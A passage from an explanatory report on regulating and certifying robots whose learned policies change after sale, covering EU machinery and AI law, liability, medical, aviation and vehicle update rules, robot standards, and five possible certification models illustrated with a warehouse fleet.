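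Many dangerous updates would not meet the definition. Retraining that doubled the rate of near misses would not meet the fourth condition if the robots needed no new guard or stability measure. A maker's own weekly updates would usually not meet the second, because the maker planned them. The maker would still have to correct a machine that no longer met the safety requirements and, if it endangered people, inform the authorities. But these duties begin when the maker has reason to believe something is wrong, whereas a new assessment could find the problem before the update was released.

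How the rule applies to learning robots depends largely on what "planned" means. It seems more sensible to read it narrowly, so that a maker has planned only the changes it described and assessed. On a broader reading, a maker could claim to have planned every result of learning because it designed the robot to learn. The rule would then have almost no effect on learning robots, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess foreseeable changes before sale. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) lists substantial modification among the topics still under discussion for the official guide, with "slow progress" after two meetings.

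### Who checks a safety function that learns?

Makers assess most machines themselves and then apply the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. The exceptions in Part A of the regulation's Annex I include safety components that rely on "machine learning approaches" for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by an EU country, must assess these. If the system is built into a robot, the notified body has to examine only that system.

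The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that makers can't avoid this step for anything in Part A. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product that must meet new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate for them.

The notified bodies will have few standards to work from. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replies that authorities can approve notified bodies without such standards by reviewing their procedures, checking their staff's competence and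 having them demonstrate an assessment on test models. That may be enough to begin, but two competent bodies could still demand quite different evidence for the same learned component.

### Does the term cover a model frozen before sale?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning in the customer's building. The dispute is over whether it also covers models trained before sale whose weights are then fixed, such as a neural network that detects people and triggers a protective stop.

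Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues for including frozen models. It attributes the risk to behaviour that is learned rather than programmed, which can be unpredictable no matter when the machine learned it. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so it would gain from a broad reading, but its point about risk is fair, because a frozen detector can miss a person in an unusual posture just as a learning one can.

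ETUC also describes the rule broadly, as requiring independent assessment whenever AI is part of a safety function. It considers Annex I clear as it stands.

The wording favours a narrower reading. If every system trained by machine learning were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats the two as separate properties. In the rule on risk assessment, the term also refers to behaviour that may evolve during the machine's life and create new hazards after sale, which doesn't describe a frozen model.

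The law's history also supports the narrow reading. The Commission first proposed independent assessment for all AI systems that ensure safety functions, and the final text replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. During the negotiations, *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) asked legislators to limit the AI Act's product rules to "products with evolving behaviour" as well, so industry evidently understood the phrase as a restriction.

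In September 2025, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) asked the Commission to delay the assessment rule until at least 24 months after the official guide explained it. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* identifies the signatories as European associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials handling. ETUC opposed any delay, partly because nobody knew when the guide would be ready. In early 2026, the associations dropped the request from a new version of their paper without giving a reason.

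The guide is still incomplete. In April 2026, its editors reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November the Commission's expert group approved four chapters, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and power lines, but that the editors had not fully agreed on the AI chapter. Even a finished guide would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation, and it can do so only when a case comes before it.

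The dispute mainly affects robot makers that build their own frozen detectors into their machines. A company that sells a learned person detector as a separate safety component will probably need a notified body on either reading, because Part B of Annex I separately lists protective devices that detect people. A maker may assess these devices itself only if it follows harmonised standards (officially recognised European ones) that cover every relevant requirement. The Commission told its expert group that independent assessment is unavoidable without such standards.

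Updates from the manufacturer are hard to classify. A detector that receives new weights once a year doesn't evolve by itself in the ordinary sense, but a fleet that pools its experience and receives new weights every minute is much harder to distinguish from one that learns on board. Robots that adapt through memory are also hard to classify, because their behaviour changes while their weights don't. The regulation refers to behaviour, so fixed weights alone shouldn't exempt them.

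### Does a learning task policy escape independent assessment?

However much a robot's policy learns after sale, the maker can probably assess the robot without a notified body if the policy has no safety function and nothing else puts the robot on the Machinery Regulation's Annex I list. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A policy that chooses routes and picks up boxes doesn't meet this definition if a separate shield protects people.

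The answer changes when the protection depends on the policy:

| Learned part of the robot | Does it have a safety function? |
|---|---|
| Warehouse policy behind a separate, fixed shield | Probably not |
| Warehouse policy that slows near people, where the risk assessment relies on that slowing | Yes |
| Critic that hands control to a recovery policy to prevent injuries | Yes |
| Balance policy that a humanoid needs in order to sit down in an emergency | Probably yes |
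| Language model that lists hazards for a semantic shield | Probably yes, if the hazards include injuries |

The boundary encourages makers to exclude learning from their safety functions, which is good engineering. But no independent party then has to examine how the task policy affects the shield. A policy that triggers the shield more often makes the robot more dangerous, even though no safety function has changed.

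A maker that assesses its own machine must apply the same safety requirements as a notified body would, including those on foreseeable evolution and movement space. But the maker decides for itself whether the machine meets them, and market surveillance authorities may not check until after an accident.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It originally applied these duties directly to AI safety components in machinery that needed independent assessment. A robot maker would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws, and the meaning of "self-evolving" would have affected its obligations under both.

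The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, moved machinery out of that part of the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, a detailed rule that the main law empowers it to adopt.

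Makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, where these cover the relevant machinery requirements. According to IBF Solutions, the EU recognised the first of these standards, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers a provider's quality management, including after sale. It can help a company organise its updates, but it doesn't set a braking distance or an acceptable rate of near misses.

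Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery "so concerning" because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. While the law was under negotiation, the German machinery association VDMA liked the idea of removing machinery but feared that complicated additions would cancel out the benefit. It said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution.

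Workers keep some protection because the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply from January 2027, but they may have to wait longer for the more detailed AI duties. The whole AI Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, a year before the Commission's new deadline. Whether protection ends up weaker depends on what the Commission writes.

The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety function. A system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for automation or performance optimisation don't qualify. This definition doesn't replace the one in the Machinery Regulation, but it suggests that legislators would also treat an ordinary task policy as outside the safety rules.

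### The AI Act's rule on planned learning

The AI Act addresses continued learning more directly than the Machinery Regulation does. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

Under such a rule, the warehouse robots' maker might state that passing speed may rise from 1.0 to 1.3 m/s, that the shield will stay fixed and that near misses will stay below a given rate. Learning within those limits would need no new assessment, but learning to drive at 1.5 m/s would. The Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes "foreseen or planned" by the maker is much vaguer because it doesn't mention documented performance limits.

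Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will distort its future inputs. The warehouse fleet's recordings of empty aisles would be a physical version of this problem.

These provisions no longer bind a robot maker merely because its product is a machine. They still apply from December 2027 to uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the AI Act, and from August 2028 they can apply to AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices. A warehouse system that assigned jobs to workers based on their individual behaviour could fall under Annex III, even if the robot's driving policy did not. It is not yet clear whether the delegated act for machinery will include a similar exception for planned learning.

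### Who pays for harm after an update?

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without the injured person having to prove negligence. It treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing update that was necessary for safety. The maker of the warehouse robots couldn't escape liability just by showing that the robots were safe on delivery and learned to drive dangerously later.

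Under the directive, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records once the injured person has presented a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. That gives manufacturers a reason to keep old policy versions, including those the Machinery Regulation doesn't clearly require them to keep. But liability compensates people after an injury, so it can't replace a check before the update.

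### Medical devices and aircraft

The United States has gone furthest in approving changes to medical devices in advance. Since 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time.

The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the maker describe the intended changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The description should also specify whether changes will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same ones. Both distinctions would be useful for robots, since a shared fleet policy is much easier to test than 1,000 policies that each adapt to a different aisle.

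A plan covers only specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan that said only "the robot will improve with experience" would therefore not be enough. Such plans work best for measurable improvements, such as better detection of a tumour. Robot makers would find it harder to specify every movement a general-purpose policy might learn.

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models trained offline and then frozen, and leaves out learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can retrain a fixed model and submit the new version for approval, but the aircraft doesn't learn from its own flights.

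This is less of a drawback in aviation than it would be in a warehouse, because makers can collect data from many flights and retrain on the ground, and aircraft operate under much more uniform conditions than robots do. Robot makers could adopt the same separation for safety functions and still let the task policy learn.

### Vehicle updates

United Nations Regulation 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, covers software updates to road vehicles. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing these updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must check whether the update affects any feature the authorities approved, and obtain a new or extended approval if it does. It must also keep records of software versions. If an update fails partway through, the vehicle must be able to restore the old software or enter a safe state.

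These rules would suit robot updates released by the manufacturer quite well. They fit a policy that changes every minute less well, because they require a decision about the effects of each release. They also focus on whether the manufacturer manages updates properly, so a well-managed update can still contain a dangerous policy.

The UN's work on AI in vehicles is at an earlier stage. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* describes an unfinished reference document, lists of definitions and uses, and a request for more time, until June 2027. (WP.29 is the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations.)

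In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and don't need federal approval before each update. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must report it to NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. Tesla and Waymo could therefore change their software quickly, and their later recall filings are public. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Ordinary warehouse robots have no equivalent federal system for approving updates or reporting incidents.

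### Robot standards

Standards translate general legal duties into detailed requirements. The main ones for industrial robots are ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot, and ISO 10218-2, which covers its installation. Their 2025 editions added guidance, previously in a separate document, on working alongside people. The standards help set the force limits, separation distances and protective stops that a shield needs, but they don't provide a method for approving a policy that changes through experience.

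ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, which is closer to the problem of a learned policy, but it predates vision-language-action models. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally.

Neither standard was written for humanoids that fall when their power goes off. ISO has begun work on 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It could specify how a robot should reach a safe position without falling on somebody. That would only partly answer the question for a learning humanoid, because its balance policy may change after testing.

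IBF Solutions points to two technical reports on AI: ISO/TR 22100-5, on machine learning in machinery, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety functions. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machinery risks, also covers unintended self-developing behaviour. The draft may conflict with EU law on a separate issue that matters for robots that work without fences. In April 2026, France told the Commission's expert group that the draft would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards were impractical, while the Machinery Regulation appears to require them.

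### China

China regulates vehicle updates more closely than robot updates. Its mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 sets requirements for vehicle software updates and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. A government notice from February 2025 also requires manufacturers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them, and forbids using updates to conceal defects. In the United States, regulators usually can't know about a change before its release.

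China has concentrated on building a system of standards for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its main parts. The framework organises the standards that experts are to write, but doesn't itself require a maker to test each new policy before a robot uses it near people.

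## What could a certificate mean for a robot whose behaviour changes?

In classic certification, an assessor confirms that a fixed design meets stated requirements, but a robot that learns can depart from that design within a day. Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robot makers did. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that after five decades of research no learning flight controller had reached commercial use, and blamed the certification process. According to *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, the usual methods of testing aviation software against its requirements assume that the software doesn't adapt.

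An assessor can certify something about a robot that keeps learning if part of the robot stays fixed or somebody keeps checking it. The five main options are to certify one version of the policy with learning switched off, a fixed shield, a range of changes approved in advance, the maker's process for producing updates, or a safety case that the maker keeps current with field data. To compare them, suppose the warehouse robots ship with a policy that passes people at 1.0 m/s, and the maker wants them to learn to pass at 1.3 m/s.

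### One version, with learning switched off

The option closest to a classic certificate covers one exact set of weights, together with the sensors, software and hardware on which the assessor tested it. The robot may not change its weights in use or adapt through memory. The maker can still use fleet data to train a faster policy on its own computers and submit it as a new version. An independent assessor, or the maker where the law permits, examines each version before release, using evidence from simulation, tests with dummies and a staged trial.

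Test results stay relevant once a robot has stopped learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes a warning from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its initial safety. The FAA (2024) also describes systems that have finished learning as deterministic, so an assessor could repeat a test and get the same result. This is only partly true of a vision-language-action model that generates movements with some randomness, but the odds of each movement stay the same.

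However, a frozen policy can become unsafe as its surroundings change. Once the warehouse robots' wheels wear, for example, the distance the robots kept from people when new is too short, even though nobody has changed the policy's weights. An assessor can limit the certificate to stated conditions and require checks such as a monthly brake test. This works well for wear, but less well for changes in workers' habits, which are harder to measure.

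Even a robot whose learned policy is frozen needs some software updates. Van der Zwaan, of the software-testing firm Solid Sands, points out that security threats require regular patches, and argues that the EU's Machinery Regulation ends the practice of assessing software once and then avoiding changes. Solid Sands sells tools for checking compilers, and the argument is more about those tools than about learned policies, but the point about patches applies to any robot on a network.

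### Could continued learning make a machine safer?

Opponents of freezing argue that a machine that can adapt can cope with faults its designers never planned for. In *Certification considerations for adaptive systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues expect adaptive controllers to make unmanned aircraft safer and more robust to failures and bad flying conditions. NASA had already tried adaptive control on a piloted F-15, using a neural network that learned in flight.

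In early 2006, NASA's engineers simulated damage to an NF-15B by freezing one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then caused more roll than pitch. Two test pilots flew the aircraft in formation with another, with and without the learning network. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports no consistent improvement from learning. In one of the first pilot's flights, the network made the aircraft more responsive and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. The second pilot experienced a side-to-side oscillation in two of the three failure settings, and rated roll control 7 on a scale where 10 is worst. Without learning, the same pilot had rated the task 3 or 4 in those settings.

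The oscillation came mainly from one learned weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. Adjusting a different weight could have corrected the problem, but a safety precaution prevented this. The engineers had made the network ignore errors below a threshold so that it wouldn't constantly react to small ones, and the roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest lowering the threshold, but note that the system could then become too sensitive.

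The pilots also learned. One gave precise flying with a frozen tail surface a rating of 5 on the first flight and a better rating of 3 on a later flight, without help from the network. This left the network less room to improve the handling than NASA had expected.

These tests support a modest case for continued learning. Adapting during use can help a damaged machine, but it can also introduce a fault, and the precautions around adaptation can keep that fault in place. The F-15's network had only 23 weights, so the engineers were able to trace the oscillation to one of them, which would be harder in a network with billions.

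Whether freezing the controller is practical depends largely on whether the machine can safely wait for an update. An aircraft with a jammed tail can't stop in mid-air while an assessor approves a new controller. A warehouse robot with worn wheels can slow down or park until an update arrives, so freezing its controller mainly reduces performance. A humanoid whose knee starts to fail while it is walking is closer to the aircraft, because it may not be able to stop safely.

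People can still be injured while a correction awaits approval if the robots keep working. Suppose robots running a frozen policy hit somebody once every 500,000 robot-hours, which in the warehouse fleet is about once a month. If the maker finds a correction but the assessor needs three months to approve it, about three more people will be hit in the meantime. The owner could avoid this by slowing the robots or closing the affected aisles, but a company that depends on its deliveries will be tempted not to.

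The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit that robots near people need a continuous loop of learning from every unexpected failure. iMerit is a data company with a commercial interest in such loops, but the argument is sensible. It doesn't require a robot to change its own weights while deployed, because the maker can run the loop on its own computers and deliver a frozen version at the end of each round.

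### A fixed shield

NASA could fly a learning controller because monitors would disconnect the network if it misbehaved, and a conventional controller would take over. An assessor could certify that kind of protection without certifying the learned policy. For the warehouse robots, an independent body would examine the shield, its sensors and the brakes before sale, and again whenever any of them changed. The evidence would include a proof that the shield's rules keep the robot within its limits, and physical tests showing that the sensors and brakes perform as the proof assumes.

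The assessor should also assume that the policy will behave as badly as it can. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how NASA tested this in simulation. NASA made the network suddenly command an extreme movement of the control surfaces and hold it. It repeated this test at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 tests.

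The first monitor failed. It was meant to disconnect the network when acceleration passed a limit, but in one test it did so at 6 g and the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of roll, the monitor never acted, because sideways acceleration reached an unacceptable level but stayed just inside the limit. The monitor had worked as specified, so an assessor who checked only for that would have approved it.

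NASA added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It sets a slow-moving window around the current command. The network can make quick corrections inside the window, but a command that keeps pushing in one direction reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command and stops the learning, and if this continues for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the conventional controller takes over. In the test that had reached 10.5 g, the peak fell to about 2.3 g. Sometimes the limiter was too restrictive and disconnected the network almost as soon as it was switched on.

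Agility Robotics' Digit 5 is a current commercial example. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is adding equipment from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot and systems that detect hazards beyond the range of the robot's own sensors. An assessor could examine this equipment without studying Digit's policy, except for the stop itself, which depends on Digit's balance controller.

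The main objection to certifying a shield is that it covers only the hazards somebody wrote down. Supporters of certification can answer that every safety assessment starts from a list of hazards, and that a short list covering the most serious injuries is worth having. That is a good answer if the certificate includes the list. Customers could work out what else to guard against from "stops before touching a person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s on a dry floor", whereas "safe near people" would mislead them.

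### Changes approved in advance

Third, the assessor could approve a range of future policies before the robot goes on sale, as the US already does for some medical devices. The maker itself then runs the agreed tests on each change, and the assessor reviews the robot again only if the maker wants to go outside the range.

The evidence has to cover the whole range, or at least show that the agreed tests would catch a bad policy within it. This is feasible when a machine has only a few settings. For example, the 2017 paper *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* describes an underwater vehicle that chooses which of its sensors to run and how fast to travel. Each time it changes these settings, its software checks them against three requirements and adds the remaining evidence to a safety argument that engineers prepared in advance.

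A neural network policy is much harder to confine. The plan might allow passing speed to rise to 1.3 m/s, but retraining the policy to do that could change anything else it does. It might keep to the speed limit but learn to turn in behind people more sharply, which nobody thought to restrict.

The maker can reduce this problem by running the full set of tests on every new policy, including tests of behaviour that isn't supposed to change, and by setting limits on outcomes such as near misses as well as on speed. The plan works best when something other than the policy enforces the limits. If the shield caps the robot's speed, the assessor doesn't need to rely on training to keep the robot below the cap.

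### A sound process for making updates

An auditor could certify the maker's process for producing policies rather than any particular policy. Before the first update, and perhaps once a year afterwards, the auditor would check that the maker keeps old failures for retesting, releases each version to a few robots first and can restore the previous one. Because written procedures are weak evidence, the auditor should also look at how past updates turned out and have the maker carry out a rollback on real robots.

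A good process can still release a bad policy. Suppose one weekly update in ten is more dangerous than the version it replaces, and the maker's tests catch 90% of these. The fleet will still receive about one such update every two years. A process certificate also doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable, so a maker could follow its procedures perfectly while setting a lax limit on near misses.

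A process certificate is the only one of the five that an assessor can easily apply to a maker with many products and frequent releases. Some bad releases are unavoidable, and a good process also shortens the time between a bad release and its withdrawal. Process certification works less well if a fleet receives new policies within a minute, because the auditor would then be certifying an automatic test, and the certificate would be only as reliable as that test.

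### A safety case that can fail

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors have traditionally reviewed it once, before the system enters service. The alternative is to keep checking its claims against field data, so that the approval lapses if the data contradict them.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, includes part of this idea. UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2023. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard is a way to judge the quality of the safety argument, not a test of the vehicle. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show whether the argument still holds after release. Koopman (2021), who helped write the standard, gives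 examples such as how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how long it spends too close to the vehicle in front.

A warehouse robot maker could borrow this method, but it would need a regulator or customer to set a numerical limit on risk. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk, so the standard alone wouldn't rule out a careful argument that one injury a month was tolerable.

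The research literature goes further than UL 4600 in connecting field data to approval. Denney, Pai and Habli's *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) proposes safety cases that engineers manage throughout a system's life. Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies the approach to *practical drift*, in which operators gradually relax precautions to improve performance. Because nothing bad happens for a while, nobody notices that the risk has risen.

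Their example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position, and a safeguard has to disconnect the network when the estimate goes wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. To clear the runway faster, operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten taxi runs, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition of failure, exceeding the agreed limit of two.

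Denney and Pai combine the old and new data and recalculate the chance of running off the side of the runway, which has risen from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Both figures fall into the same official risk category, so a category check would show no change, even though the new figure is 1.49 times the old one. If operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved level, possibly without a single accident having occurred.

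The method works only if the operators keep counting failures by the original definition. If they had redefined failure to match the relaxed rule, some or all of the four failures would have disappeared from the record. The warehouse maker could make this mistake by shortening the near-miss distance once its robots start passing people faster.

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) propose rules for responding to a rise in estimated risk. If the risk stays below the target, engineers improve the weak safeguard or accept the risk. If it passes the target, operation stops. They also warn against rewriting the safety argument often, since an argument that needs changing after deployment was already invalid. This principle is hard to follow with a learning robot, because its maker will want to revise the argument whenever the policy improves.

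A rare failure can have too little effect on the numbers. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106 gets a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. More uncertainty was then added by hand, because the test images might not have been good enough to justify so much confidence.

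Ordinary statistical updating barely changes an estimate when one failure follows a long good record. If the warehouse robots had 10,000 encounters without a collision and then one collision, the estimated chance of a safe encounter would fall only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Herd and Heinemann's rule moves belief directly to disbelief when an indicator fails, then rebuilds belief slowly. The result is more useful as an alarm than as a measure of risk, because it no longer estimates how often failures happen. Herd and Heinemann have demonstrated the rule only in a driving simulator.

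### Would anyone keep such a safety case up to date?

The most practical objection is that a live safety case may be too much work to maintain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists as obstacles the large volume of incoming evidence, the difficulty of automatically revising an argument when a system's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, write that practical applications are still scarce.

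Even ordinary safety cases are less well supported than their wide use suggests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. These give reasons to expect safety cases to prevent accidents, but don't measure whether they do.

Supporters can reply that most of the evidence doesn't need to go into the argument. Hawkins and Ryan propose choosing what to monitor by analysing the safety case, instead of using whatever data are available. If the warehouse argument assumes that robots brake at 2 m/s² and that people walk no faster than 1.6 m/s, the maker needs to measure those two things and can ignore most of the rest. Buysse and colleagues start with robot arms that work beside people, whose speed and force limits are obvious indicators. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification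 and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method, ReASSURE, that identifies which parts of a safety case an update affects, so engineers don't have to redo all of it.

The work therefore seems manageable for a fleet with one shared policy and a weekly update. It would be much harder for 1,000 robots that each learn separately, because an indicator averaged over the fleet could hide one robot that had learned something dangerous.

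### Five certificates for a faster fleet

The five certificates would treat the warehouse robots' plan to pass people at 1.3 m/s quite differently:

| What the certificate covers | Allows | Forbids | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, learning off | 1.0 m/s now, and 1.3 m/s once an assessor has passed a new version | All learning on the robots | Workers who stop watching for familiar robots |
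| Fixed shield | Any speed at which the shield can keep its distance | Learning that alters the shield | A fast pass that startles someone off a ladder |
| Pre-approved changes | Speeds up to 1.3 m/s, if the policy passes the agreed tests | 1.5 m/s, or a new kind of task | New behaviour that the plan and its tests left out |
| Update process | Any speed that the maker's own tests approve | Releases that skip a test | A dangerous policy that passes the tests |
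| Live safety case | 1.3 m/s while the indicators stay within their limits | 1.3 m/s after an indicator fails | Harm that no indicator measures, and the first injuries from a rare fault |

Most of these options can be combined. An independent body could certify a shield that caps passing speed at 1.3 m/s and keeps 2.53 m of separation, which is enough at that speed even with worn wheels. The task policy could then learn under an approved plan, with weekly releases from an audited process. This would keep the safety function fixed while the rest of the robot improves, giving both sides of the debate most of what they want.

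Field data would show whether the combination still worked. The maker could agree in advance to return all robots to 1.0 m/s if the shield starts to activate twice as often, and a doubling would be detectable within a day in a fleet this large. Withdrawing permission for the higher speed is also more realistic than withdrawing the whole certificate, because a customer would resist a rule that could shut down 1,000 robots over one bad reading.

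A certificate for one frozen task policy rules out learning on the robot. If new policies arrive every minute, there is no time to test them with dummies, so the plan and the process contribute little, and the shield and the indicators have to provide nearly all the protection. Weekly releases slow learning somewhat but leave time for all the other checks.

The maker also shouldn't control the indicators alone. It collects the data, chooses the thresholds and loses money whenever the robots slow down, so it has a reason to see each alarm as false. The assessor should approve any change to a threshold and receive the measurements directly from the fleet.
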